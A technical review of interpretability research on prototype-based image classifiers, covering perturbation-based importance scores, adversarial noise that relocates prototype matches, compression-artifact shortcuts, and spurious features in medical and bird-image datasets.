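Weighting local importance by similarity score almost eliminates the effect of poor matches when there are two photographs, but it may not do so over the whole training set. Suppose a prototype scores 4 on the 30 photographs of its own species, with a local importance of 1.5, and 0.1 on the other 5,964, with a local importance of 0. The plain average importance would be 0.0075 and the weighted average 0.25, more than 30 times as high. The weighted average is still only a sixth of the importance in the photographs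 of the prototype's own species, because the poor matches are so numerous that they carry most of the total weight. A global score is therefore best compared with the global scores of other prototypes. Averaging over only the 20 or so closest matches would give a number that can be interpreted on its own.

### What the 2,000 prototypes depend on

Nauta and colleagues trained their ProtoPNet on CUB with a DenseNet-121 backbone. In the first version, the network classified 77.42 percent of the test photographs correctly, below the 80.2 percent Chen and colleagues had reported. Nauta and colleagues did not know why, but they noticed the network was fitting its training photographs too closely.

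In the revision, saturation and contrast have small effects that vary little between prototypes. The effects of hue, shape and texture vary widely, so some prototypes depend on them heavily and others hardly at all. A label of "contrast matters somewhat" would therefore fit almost any prototype, while a label for hue, shape or texture distinguishes between prototypes that may look equally plausible on the screen.

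In the first version, only hue and shape varied widely, while texture had the same modest spread as contrast and saturation. The revision moved texture into the widely varying group, but it changed several things at once, including the strengths of the edits and the averaging, so comparing the versions does not show which change was responsible. Whether texture sets prototypes apart is a basic question about what a network has learned, and the answer changed with the measuring procedure. I would put more weight on the revised result because its edits share a common scale, but not much on any ranking of the five properties.

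Many individual explanations are unsurprising. Hue, contrast and shape were important for a photograph of a lazuli bunting, a small bird with a bright blue head. Nauta and colleagues connect these to the blue plumage, the white belly against black feathers, and the white stripes on the wing. Color was unimportant for their two matching pelican patches, and they conclude that the network matched them by the shape of the beak. Some other prototypes depended on only one property. One responded only to shape and another only to texture, which could not be guessed from the picture.

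The first version labeled a property important if its score was above zero and unimportant if it was below. Scores of 0.001 and 1 therefore got the same label, so the numbers are more useful than the labels.

### Prototypes whose pictures mislead

The method is most useful for what this literature calls misleading prototypes, where a person notices one property in the picture but the network responds to another.

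A clear example is a prototype from an image of a spotted catbird, a green bird with dotted plumage. Texture, contrast and saturation score as important for this prototype, and hue as unimportant. Nauta and colleagues conclude that it responds to the dots, although the patch is so green that a person would expect the network to look for green birds.

They checked this against unaltered photographs by looking at the test photographs of other species that scored highest against the catbird prototype. These birds were not green, but they had dotted patterns that stood out from the background. This supports the explanation better than the importance scores alone, because it does not depend on the quality of any edit. It shows that a patch does not have to be green to score high. It is less certain that dots are enough, since all of these photographs were chosen for their high scores. Testing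 that would also require looking for dotted birds that scored low.

Another prototype shows webbed feet. A person would probably assume that it matches on the distinctive webbed shape, but its matches depend on the red hue. A third shows a red eye, which is the first thing a person notices in the patch, but the network responds to stripes. In both cases, a user who trusted the picture would make wrong predictions about new photographs, expecting the foot prototype to match webbed feet of any color and the eye prototype to match red eyes on birds without stripes.

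The method produces a number for texture, not a word like "dots" or "stripes", so a person has to look at the patch and decide which texture the number refers to. For the catbird, the matching photographs confirm that guess. Without such a check, the user is again interpreting a picture by eye, though with fewer possibilities to choose from. The same limit applies to color, since a user who learns that hue is important still has to work out which hue.

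The five properties also limit the possible answers. A prototype that responds to traces of file compression would probably appear to depend on texture, because denoising removes those traces along with feather detail. The user would then look for a pattern in the plumage and might well find one.

### How reliable are the importance scores?

Nauta and colleagues leave the overlap between edits to future work. They score the five properties separately, but reducing contrast also makes dots fainter, and denoising can round off a small beak. For the catbird, the network may be responding to a single feature, dots that stand out, which the texture, contrast and saturation edits all weaken. Scoring edits applied in pairs would help test this. If weakening contrast and texture together lowers the similarity score no more than weakening either one alone, the two edits are probably removing the same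 thing.

Editing two properties together can also reveal that the network uses a property that single edits make look unimportant. Suppose a prototype responds to a bird's crown when it is either red or striped. If the crown is both, changing the hue leaves the stripes and smoothing the stripes leaves the red, so the score may hardly fall in either case. Both properties would look unimportant, although removing them together would destroy the match. A low importance score for a property therefore shows only that the match survives without it, and the network may still use it.

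The hue edit cannot change a black-and-white wing, so hue will look unimportant there whether or not the network is sensitive to it. The catbird result is informative because the patch is green, so the edit does change it.

The edits also produce photographs unlike any in the training set. A score may fall because the network used hue, or because unnatural colors disrupt its features more generally. The first version's training recipe suggests that this problem would not affect all five properties equally. Nauta and colleagues followed the original ProtoPNet recipe and added rotated, distorted, sheared and mirrored copies of the photographs. The network was therefore trained on distorted shapes, but the recipe they describe includes no changes of color. Keeping the edits small, as the revision does by setting a common distance, should reduce the problem without removing it.

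#### Training photographs and new photographs

The global scores come from training photographs, so Nauta and colleagues need to show that the scores also hold for photographs the network has not seen. In the revision, they use a Welch test, which checks whether two groups have the same mean, to compare the scores from training and test photographs. They report p-values below 3.5⁻¹¹ and conclude that there is no significant difference.

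This is backwards. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two means were equal, so a tiny p-value is evidence that they differ. Taken literally, 3.5⁻¹¹ is about one in a million, and if it is a typo for 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, the p-value is far smaller. Either way, the test as reported contradicts the claim it is supposed to support.

The claim could still be roughly true. With thousands of values on each side, a Welch test can detect a difference far too small to matter. Some difference is also to be expected, since the prototypes are patches of training photographs and the first version's network had overfitted to those photographs. One cannot tell from a p-value whether an explanation carries over to the test photographs. It would be more useful to know how large the difference is, and how often a prototype's most important property on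 the training photographs is also its most important one on the test photographs.

#### Consistency between similar prototypes

In the first version, Nauta and colleagues also compared prototypes of the same species, with 45 pairs per species and 9,000 in all. For each pair, they measured the distance between the two prototypes' lists of five global scores. The average distance was 0.119 overall and 0.013 for the 194 pairs whose prototypes were within 0.15 of each other in latent space but not identical. They concluded that the explanations are consistent and robust for prototypes that look alike.

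However, this result follows almost automatically from the formula. An importance score is the difference between a patch's similarity scores before and after an edit, and each similarity score depends only on the patch's distance from the prototype. If two prototypes nearly coincide, the patch is nearly the same distance from both, before and after any edit, so their importance scores must be nearly the same. Even a method with badly chosen edits would pass this test.

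Nauta and colleagues also defined "visually similar" as close in latent space, to avoid judging by eye. This assumes that the network and people agree on what looks similar, which their paper questions. Their comparison does support the narrower finding that some prototypes are redundant. In their network, 82 of the 2,000 prototypes were identical to another, and further pairs were so close that showing both to a user would add little.

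#### Do the explanations help anyone?

Nauta and colleagues say their explanations improve simulatability, a person's ability to work out the network's answer from the image and the explanation. They did not test this on people. They point out that there is no ground truth for what a trained network looks for, so they analyze examples instead.

Simulatability is about whether people can predict the network's behavior, so one can test it without knowing the ground truth. An experimenter could show participants the catbird prototype and two new patches, one plain green and one brown with dots, and ask which patch the network scores higher. Half of the participants would also see the importance scores. If the method works, this half should do better than the other half, especially on misleading prototypes. The study could also show whether ordinary users understand a line such as "saturation: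 important", which means little to someone who has never edited a photograph.

### Kidney stones

Doctors may be more likely than birdwatchers to need such explanations. The method's best-documented later use is in urology, where the type of a kidney stone determines the treatment used to prevent new ones.

To identify a stone's type, a urologist normally breaks it up with a laser, guided by a thin flexible camera called a ureteroscope, and extracts the fragments, which usually takes at least half an hour. A biologist examines the fragments under a microscope and describes their colors, textures and structure in standardized terms. The laboratory then grinds them to powder and determines their chemical composition by infrared spectroscopy. The results often take weeks. Only a few urologists can recognize a stone's type on the screen during the operation, so a classifier that could do this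 would save time. Its answers would be easier to check if it gave reasons in the biologists' terms.

Flores-Araiza and colleagues first applied a ProtoPNet to this problem in 2023. The network sorted endoscopic images into six types of stone with 88.21 percent accuracy, according to *Part-Prototypes Models in Medical Imaging* (De Santi, Piparo and colleagues, 2024), a review that had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted. To see what the prototypes responded to, Flores-Araiza's team altered hue, texture, contrast, shape, brightness and saturation. Nauta and colleagues had not included brightness, but testing it makes sense here because the light inside the urinary tract changes constantly as the camera moves.

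The same group then changed the training objective to keep the prototypes from becoming nearly identical, a common problem when there are few training images. In *Improving Prototypical Parts Abstraction for Case-Based Reasoning Explanations*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2024) report an average accuracy of 90.37 percent over the six types, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 88.2 percent and a standard deviation of 2.1 points for the best earlier method in their comparison.

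Their network reports hue, saturation, intensity and texture descriptors for each prototype. These descriptors are the local importance scores of Nauta and colleagues. The program perturbs the image, computes the similarity again and subtracts the new score from the old. It also computes global descriptors for each prototype. As printed, the algorithm does not keep the location of the patch fixed, so a drop in the score, or the lack of one, could be partly due to the best match moving to another part of the stone.

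The descriptors suit this task better than they suit bird classification, because biologists already describe stones by color and texture. A biologist who knows that a type is recognizable by its color can object if the network matched it by texture. A layperson looking at a warbler usually doesn't know which feature the match should depend on.

Lighting makes the numbers harder to interpret, though. Flores-Araiza and colleagues chose perturbations that occur naturally in their images, such as changes in illumination. If a prototype's score falls sharply when the image gets darker, the network may be using the stone's brightness as evidence of its type, as a biologist might, or it may be failing to recognize the same stone under weaker light. A doctor would welcome the first explanation but worry about the second, and the descriptor is the same for both. Photographing one stone under several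 lights would distinguish the two explanations.

Flores-Araiza and colleagues say that the descriptor with the highest local score reveals the key feature behind a match. That inference is reliable only if the image edits are equally strong, which is why Nauta and colleagues tuned theirs. The gain in accuracy is not evidence for or against the inference, because the program calculates the descriptors from similarity scores after the network has classified the stone, and the predicted type would be the same without them.

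### Marking the shared features

*This part looks alike this* (2025) also aims to explain why an example and its prototype belong together, but without altering the image one property at a time. It uses an explanation method that works with any classifier to score the importance of features in an example and in its nearest prototype, then highlights the features that matter in both, called alike parts. The same scores are used in selecting the prototypes, to make them more varied. The paper reports that, in experiments on six datasets, highlighting alike parts improved users' comprehension while accuracy stayed the same or rose.

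Highlighting shows a user where to look, and the importance scores of Nauta and colleagues indicate which visual property to look for there. Most people would still see a highlighted catbird wing as green, and the label "texture" alone would not tell them which part of the bird the network had compared.

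## Can a change that people cannot see move a prototype to another part of the image?

Nauta and colleagues edited properties that a person can name, such as color. Hoffmann and colleagues instead added noise too faint for a person to notice, chosen so that a prototype would score high in the wrong place. Their "Head on Stomach" experiment tests one half of the two-way condition, that patches the network scores as similar should also look similar to a person. This half fails if a bird's stomach scores high against a stored picture of a head while still looking like a stomach.

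### Searching for the noise

Each run starts with a test photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly and one of the prototypes that score highest on it, such as a head prototype that matches the bird's head. The experimenter picks a place in the photograph where the match would make no sense. A program then searches for noise that moves the match there.

Write S for the grid positions where the prototype scored highest at first, T for the new positions, and g(i) for the similarity score at position i of the noisy photograph. The program tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

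L = (average of g(i) over T) − (average of g(i) over S).

Both terms matter because ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of a prototype's 49 scores. If the noise raised the stomach's score from 1 to 4 but left the head's at 5, L would be −1 and the best match would still be the head. If the noise also lowered the head's score to 2, L would be 2 and the best match would move to the stomach.

Without a limit on the noise, the program could paint a head on the stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3 percent of the range. They add noise only to the patches that matter for the two scores. They say people cannot see the change, which is plausible at this size, but they did not test this on people.

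The search uses projected gradient descent, a standard way of making images that fool classifiers. Because the program has full access to the network, it can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase L. It moves each value by 2/255 in that direction, pulls back any past the limit, and repeats this 40 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on ProtoPNets with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19). In one example, a head prototype correctly matches the head of a bird of the same species. After the program adds the noise, the prototype scores even higher on the bird's stomach. The researchers call the scores on the noisy photographs remarkably high, and they consider even a 4 high. Two vectors that score 4 are nearly identical, so the noise can give a stomach almost the same features as a head.

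### Why the species stays the same

ProtoPNet still classified the noisy photographs correctly. This is possible because the last layer receives a prototype's score without its position, which only determines where the rectangle appears on the user's screen. A head prototype that scores 5 on a stomach adds as many points to the species' total as one that scores 5 on a head.

The noise could still have changed the predicted species by disturbing other prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues evaluated only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the noise. They don't report how many photographs this excluded, but they say misclassification was not a problem in this experiment.

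### What counts as a success

To measure how often the attack works, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 200 test photographs at random from those the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they took the five prototypes with the highest scores and tried to move each one to a different, arbitrary patch. An attempt succeeded if the prototype then scored higher at the new patch than at the original. A photograph counted as a success if any of its five prototypes moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 percent with ResNet-34.

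The success rate for a single prototype must be lower. If the five attempts were independent, rates of about 65 and 41 percent per prototype would produce these figures. But the attempts share a photograph and a network, so they are surely not independent, and the true rates could be higher or lower.

The rule also accepts a move to any other patch, even an adjacent one, so a match that shifts from a bird's crown to its eye counts as much as one that lands on the stomach. The new patch doesn't need a high score either. It only has to beat the original patch, whose score the noise is also pushing down. So the 99.5 percent measures how often faint noise could move at least one important prototype to another patch. The striking examples show how bad the result can get, but a head prototype ends up on a stomach with a score above 4 in some smaller percentage of cases.

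### Adversarial training as a remedy

Adversarial training adds noise of this kind to the training photographs so that the network learns to classify them correctly anyway. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it was not obvious this would help, because the method protects the predicted class, and the problem here is that the prototype moves. They trained two ProtoPNets this way for 10 epochs, using a fast method that generates the noise in a single gradient step. The table gives their results in percent. The ordinary attack uses noise designed to change the predicted species instead of moving a prototype.

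| Backbone and training | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy under an ordinary attack | Photographs with a moved prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

The attack succeeds far less often after adversarial training, but the network loses about 20 points of accuracy on clean photographs. One of the main reasons for using a ProtoPNet is that it loses little accuracy, and adversarial training removes that reason. The improvement may also look larger than it is, because each network's 200 photographs came from those it classified correctly, and for the adversarially trained networks these are probably the easier ones.

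Better training methods may avoid this drawback. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network that identifies birds from spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time). Their method penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and noisy inputs, and also perturbs the network's weights. Performance on clean recordings improved by up to 10.5 percent relative to the original.

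They also attacked the prototypes directly, with noise that pushes a recording's latent vectors toward a randomly chosen prototype. At a noise limit of 0.1, their combined robustness score rose from 0.27 with ordinary training to 0.65 with adversarial training. Most of this gain was in classification. The component that measures how much classification performance survives rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while the one that measures how well the latent vectors resist the push rose from 0.74 to 0.94. Even with ordinary training, the vectors were fairly hard to move toward an arbitrary prototype. Hoffmann and colleagues had an easier task because they moved a prototype that already matched the bird.

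It is unclear whether the gain on clean inputs would carry over to photographs. Heinrich and colleagues trained on recordings that focus on individual birds and tested on general recordings of a habitat, so noise in training may have prepared the network for that difference. CUB's training and test photographs do not differ in this way.

### Is this just the usual weakness of deep networks?

Researchers have known since 2014 that faint noise can fool deep networks, so one could object that the experiment shows nothing specific to prototypes. The zeros in the table support this objection, since noise of the same size, designed to change the prediction, makes a standard ProtoPNet misclassify every test photograph. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports something similar for a newer prototype network trained on images of ballots. Even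 attackers without access to the network's parameters could fool it, and measured by accuracy alone, it was as vulnerable as traditional models.

Hoffmann and colleagues accept that adversarial noise is a known weak spot and call this result "not overly surprising", but they say that applying such noise to a network's interpretability mechanism is new. That claim is a little too strong, because *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) had already attacked an earlier prototype network, which compares whole images of digits with 15 prototypes. Clean digits were closest to a prototype of the right digit, while attacked digits were closest to a prototype of a wrong one. For example, a 2 might be matched to a 0. The noise limit in that test was 0.3, about ten times Hoffmann and colleagues' limit if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such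 images.

A better reply to the objection is that measuring accuracy would never reveal the problem in the Head on Stomach experiment. Ordinary adversarial noise makes the answer wrong, which anyone who knows the right answer can notice, but in this experiment the answer is right and the displayed reason is absurd. Even if the weakness comes from the backbone, the prototypes inherit it, so a high similarity score cannot guarantee that two patches look alike.

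The objection does have force on how often this matters. Someone has to compute the noise deliberately, with access to the network, and ordinary photographs do not contain it. The experiment refutes the claim that a high score always means visible likeness, but it does not show that users often see misleading matches. With birds, a user would also notice a head matched to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues are more worried about medical images, where people are worse at spotting a nonsensical match.

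### Random noise

One can test whether prototypes stay in the same place without an attacker by adding random noise to the image. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) lists this kind of stability, which it calls continuity, among the properties to evaluate. Continuity means that a slightly changed image that gets the same classification should also get the same explanation.

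Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned the idea into a stability score. CUB labels the locations of 15 body parts, such as the eye, back and breast. For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, they drew a 72 × 72 pixel box around the best match and listed the parts inside it. Then they added noise and listed the parts again. The stability score is the share of cases where the two lists are identical.

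The score was 53.8 to 60.4 percent for ProtoPNet, depending on the backbone, 19.8 to 28.9 percent for ProtoTree, and 58.2 to 67.5 percent for TesNet. Huang and colleagues' redesigned network reached 63.5 to 72.1 percent. Unlike the adversarially trained ProtoPNets, it was also more accurate than the standard ProtoPNet, and the more stable networks generally classified better. They report that adversarial noise gave results consistent with those for random noise.

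If the box shifts by a few pixels and the eye drops out of it, the lists differ and the prototype counts as unstable. So a score of 57 percent does not mean that the prototype jumps to another part of the bird in the other 43 percent of cases.

The noise may also be visible. Its standard deviation is 0.2, on an unstated scale. If that is the scale on which networks usually receive pixel values, the standard deviation is about 11 of the 255 brightness levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is 51 levels, which would look like heavy grain. So the score shows that prototypes are sensitive to noise, but not necessarily to noise that people cannot see.

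### Noise outside the rectangle

A prototype's score can also change when the part of the picture it supposedly matched stays the same. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by altering only the pixels outside the displayed rectangle. For each test photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype and searched, again with 40 gradient steps, for changes that would lower its score. These changes would not affect the score if it depended only on what the rectangle contains.

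They measured how far the rectangle moved (100 percent minus the overlap between the old and new rectangles), how much the score fell, and how accuracy changed. They also retrained each network with random regions of the photographs hidden to reduce the effect. For most networks, they added a penalty if the score map changed when only the highlighted region remained visible. The table gives the results in percent, before and after retraining.

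| Network | Change in the rectangle's location | Fall in the score | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

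Changes elsewhere in the photograph reduced the standard ProtoPNet's top score by almost a quarter. This confirms by experiment what Carmichael and colleagues had argued from receptive fields, that the rectangle does not contain everything the score depends on. The 24 percent change in location is harder to interpret because it is an average. It could mean that every rectangle slid sideways by about 14 percent of its width, which a user might not notice, or that 24 percent of the rectangles moved to an entirely different place and the rest stayed still.

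Sacha and colleagues allowed much larger changes than Hoffmann and colleagues, up to 0.4, which is probably at least 23 of the 255 levels. People might well see noise of that size, so the test is better evidence about where the score comes from than about invisible changes. Retraining with an extra penalty reduced the effect, though only barely for ProtoPool, and did not lower accuracy on clean photographs. The penalty made training about 40 percent longer.

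### Birds matched to cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network whose backbone is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. After training it on CUB, they replaced each prototype with the closest match from a set of car photographs and retrained the network. Its explanations for bird classifications then showed parts of cars.

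Accuracy fell only slightly with the two better backbones, from 86.1 to 83.6 percent with one and from 87.2 to 85.7 percent with the other. With the smallest backbone, it fell from 84.5 to 77.8 percent. In one explanation, the most important evidence that a bird is a least auklet is the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of a possible 4.

Some of these matches are less arbitrary than they look, because the program picked the car patches closest to the original prototypes, and several pairs share an obvious color, such as blue plumage and blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn against taking too much comfort in this, because people who look for a resemblance tend to find one, including when the prototypes are pictures of birds. They conclude that prototype networks guarantee correctness no better than black boxes do, and can create a false sense of security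 because they look interpretable. They also trained prototype networks to change their answer whenever a small mark appeared in an image, without the mark showing up in the explanation.

Swapping prototypes requires control over the network, and a user who saw car doors beside a warbler would know that something was wrong. The swap would be harder to notice in a second version of the experiment, in which Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes with patches from photographs of 13 bird species that they had not found in CUB. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.8 points, and each match still showed the user a bird, though never one of the species that the network was classifying.

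## Can compression artifacts become what a prototype recognizes?

In the Head on Stomach experiment, patches that look nothing alike got high scores. The two-way condition can also fail when two patches look alike to a person but get very different scores. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression, which is far more common than an attacker's noise because most cameras and websites save pictures as JPEGs.

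JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strengths of these patterns, most heavily for the fine ones, because people notice those least. A quality setting controls how heavily it rounds. The rounding leaves compression artifacts, such as faint edges between blocks and ripples beside sharp outlines.

### Compressing half of the species

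Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100 of the 200 CUB species at random, compressed their photographs at 20 percent quality, and trained ProtoPNets with the same three backbones as before. As a result, every photograph of those 100 species has heavy artifacts, and no others do. The researchers say this could happen by accident when people collect training pictures from different sources.

For testing, they took a photograph of a compressed species and gave the network the compressed version. If the network classified it correctly, they noted the prototype with the highest score. Then they gave the network the original photograph and recorded that prototype's score again. To a person, both versions resemble the prototype about equally, so the score should hardly change.

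The score fell considerably in the examples they show. They chose these examples because the effect appeared in them, and they report no average over the test set, so the examples show that large drops happen but not how often.

A large drop also means that the two versions of the photograph are far apart in latent space. Suppose a patch scores 4.0 in the compressed version and 1.44 in the original. By ProtoPNet's formula, the distances to the prototype are about 0.14 and 0.56 (squared distances of 0.0186 and 0.31). The two versions of the patch must then be at least 0.42 apart, three times the distance between the compressed patch and the prototype. In latent space, the compressed patch would be closer to the prototype, which comes from another photograph, than to its own original.

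Hoffmann and colleagues say that people barely notice the artifacts, but they did not test this. A quality of 20 percent is low enough that a careful viewer might see blocks in a smooth sky. But the two-way condition only requires that the patches look alike, and a compressed woodpecker's head still looks like the same head.

### A different set of reasons for the same bird

The drop would be fairly harmless if removing the artifacts lowered every score by the same factor. Each species' total would shrink by that factor, so the same species would still have the highest total, and the user would see the same prototypes in the same order.

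To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues took the 75 prototypes that scored highest on a compressed photograph and plotted their scores beside those on the original. They then did the same starting from the original's top 75. The few prototypes that ranked highest on one version generally did not rank highest on the other, so a user who looked up the same bird twice, once from a compressed file, could get two different explanations. The plots cover only three photographs, one per backbone, and these are the same three that illustrate the drop in scores. The accuracies are stronger evidence because they cover the whole test set.

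### What the accuracies reveal

Hoffmann and colleagues tested each network on two versions of the CUB test set, one with the same 100 species compressed as in training and the other with only original photographs. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent, next to that of ProtoPNets trained on the ordinary dataset. The last column is estimated from the published figures.

| Backbone | Ordinary ProtoPNet, original photographs | Trained with compressed species, tested with the same species compressed | Trained with compressed species, tested on original photographs | Estimate for original photographs of the compressed species |
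|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 10 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 18 |

The artifacts make the task easier by narrowing the candidates from 200 species to 100, which would explain why these networks beat the ordinary ones by 2.6 to 4.7 points when the test photographs have the same artifacts. When a photograph of a compressed species lacks the artifacts, the network usually mistakes it for one of the 100 uncompressed species.

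Accuracy on the compressed species is much lower than the overall figure of about 45 percent. Photographs of the uncompressed species are identical in both test sets, so the network gets the same ones right each time. ResNet-18's entire loss of 35.44 points therefore comes from the compressed species. They make up about half of the test photographs, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about 71 points.

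The published figures do not include the accuracy before the drop. If the network did equally well on both halves of the species before the artifacts were removed, its accuracy fell from 80.19 percent to about 9 percent. The two halves may not have been equally easy, so the final accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower, but it cannot be much above 29 percent because the starting accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

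A developer who tested such a network only on pictures from the same sources as the training data would see an improvement over the ordinary ProtoPNet. The failure appears only when the pictures are in a different format.

### Why the prototype's picture does not show this

Projection ties each prototype of a species whose training photographs were compressed to a patch from one of those photographs. The stored vector can therefore encode both the bird's head and the compression artifacts, but the user sees one head beside another and finds the match sensible. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the explanations for compressed photographs agree with human reasoning, but conclude that the artifacts affect the network's decision and that the explanation does not show this.

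The pictures do not show whether color, texture or shape produced a match, as the survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out for medical networks. Compression is harder to spot than any of these because it affects every patch of the photograph, so a heat map showing where a match occurred cannot single it out. A user could detect a match's dependence on compression by saving the photograph in another format and comparing the scores, but would first have to suspect compression.

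### Compressing photographs at random

Hoffmann and colleagues then gave every training photograph, whatever its species, a 50 percent chance of being compressed at 20 percent quality. ResNet-18 was 74.70 percent accurate on the test set with half of the species compressed and 76.32 percent accurate on the original test set. The figures were also close for ResNet-34 (76.58 and 77.70) and VGG-19 (74.59 and 76.30).

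This reduces accuracy on original photographs only slightly. The ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks did about as well as ordinary ProtoPNets, and the ResNet-34 network lost about two points, whereas adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The scores of the top prototypes also changed much less erratically between the compressed and original versions, but they still changed, so similar accuracies do not guarantee similar explanations.

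The remedy only works for an artifact the developer has thought of, and it may be less effective on a dataset that already has the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues do not say whether half of the species were already compressed when they added random compression, but judging by the accuracies, they probably started from the original photographs. If some species exist only as heavily compressed files, compressing half of the other species' photographs still leaves a clue, because every clean photograph belongs to one of those species. To remove the clue, the developer would have to compress every photograph to the same quality.

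### Artifacts that nobody planted

Hoffmann and colleagues added the artifacts to their dataset on purpose. The clearest case of a prototype network learning an artifact already in its training data comes from skin cancer classification. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a public collection of skin photographs. About half of the photographs of benign lesions include a colored oval chart for calibrating colors, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore learn to treat the chart as evidence that a lesion is benign.

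In PIP-Net, each prototype is one entry in the backbone's feature vectors, whereas ProtoPNet stores each prototype as a separate vector. Users see a PIP-Net prototype as a set of image patches in which that entry is high. Nauta and colleagues found 43 prototypes related to the charts. They used a loose criterion, counting a prototype if a fifth of the places where it appeared overlapped with a chart, but the pictures of ten of these prototypes plainly show charts.

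To find out whether the network relied on the charts, the researchers tested it on photographs of malignant lesions with charts pasted in. Accuracy fell from 67.0 percent without the charts to 9.1 percent with them. The charts and the prototypes that respond to them were found in real data, but the pasted photographs were staged, and no malignant lesion in the original collection appears beside a chart. The 9.1 percent therefore measures how strongly the network depends on the charts, not how often it would misdiagnose a patient.

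Nauta and colleagues chose this dataset because its charts were a known problem, but they discovered a problem in another dataset, of hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital, by inspecting the prototypes. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 responded only to one type of view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. These patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the type of view itself predicts a fracture. When they disabled these prototypes, the network had no evidence for or against a fracture in roughly half of the images with this view.

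An experiment with COVID-19 X-rays more closely resembles the JPEG experiment. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) trained a ProtoPNet on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images from two collections. One collection dates from 2017, before COVID-19, so all the positive images must have come from the other. The network learned prototypes that responded to marks left when the images were taken or annotated. On images from two further collections, its F1 score, which combines the share of positive images it found with the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was 0.26 out of 1.

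#### Recognizing the hospital

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, measured the effect of such a mixture of sources. They trained 11 ProtoPNets to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. The numbers of images with and without pneumonia were always equal, but the share of pneumonia images from the first hospital system rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They created this imbalance deliberately, but the differences between the hospitals' images were real.

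When all the pneumonia images in training came from one hospital system and all the other images came from a second, the network was almost 100 percent accurate on test images arranged the same way. Its accuracy fell to near zero when the hospital systems were swapped in the test images, and to 50 percent, the same as guessing, when they were evenly mixed, because it had learned to recognize the hospital system. Training on an even mixture gave the best accuracy on evenly mixed test images, but that was only 63.89 percent, so some of the networks' difficulty came from the task itself.

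Gautam and colleagues attribute the effect to text printed on the X-rays, such as orientation labels. They located the text with relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network to individual pixels. The prototypes already responded to text when the split between hospitals was 60 to 40. The text is probably not the whole explanation. Hospitals may also differ in their scanners and image processing, and a network that used those differences would produce the same accuracies. A method that highlights pixels would reveal a printed label more easily than a faint difference spread over the whole image.

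### Can one remove the prototypes that learned the artifact?

If an artifact has its own prototypes, a person can switch them off by setting their weights to zero. When Nauta and colleagues did this to the chart prototypes, without retraining the network, accuracy on malignant lesions with pasted charts rose from 9.1 to 65.7 percent. Overall accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only from 94.1 to 93.5 percent.

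The same idea failed on a ProtoPNet. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) pasted a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, onto every stop sign in the training images. The network then recognized all the stop signs with a square but only 6.5 percent of those without one. The heat maps of two of the ten stop sign prototypes seemed to cover part of the square, though none clearly focused on it. Removing these two prototypes reduced accuracy on signs with a square to 21.6 percent, which suggested that they were responsible for most of the network's response to it. But after the researchers retrained the last layer, accuracy on these signs rose to 88.8 percent, while accuracy on clean signs was only 38.2 percent. The remaining prototypes evidently responded to the square too.

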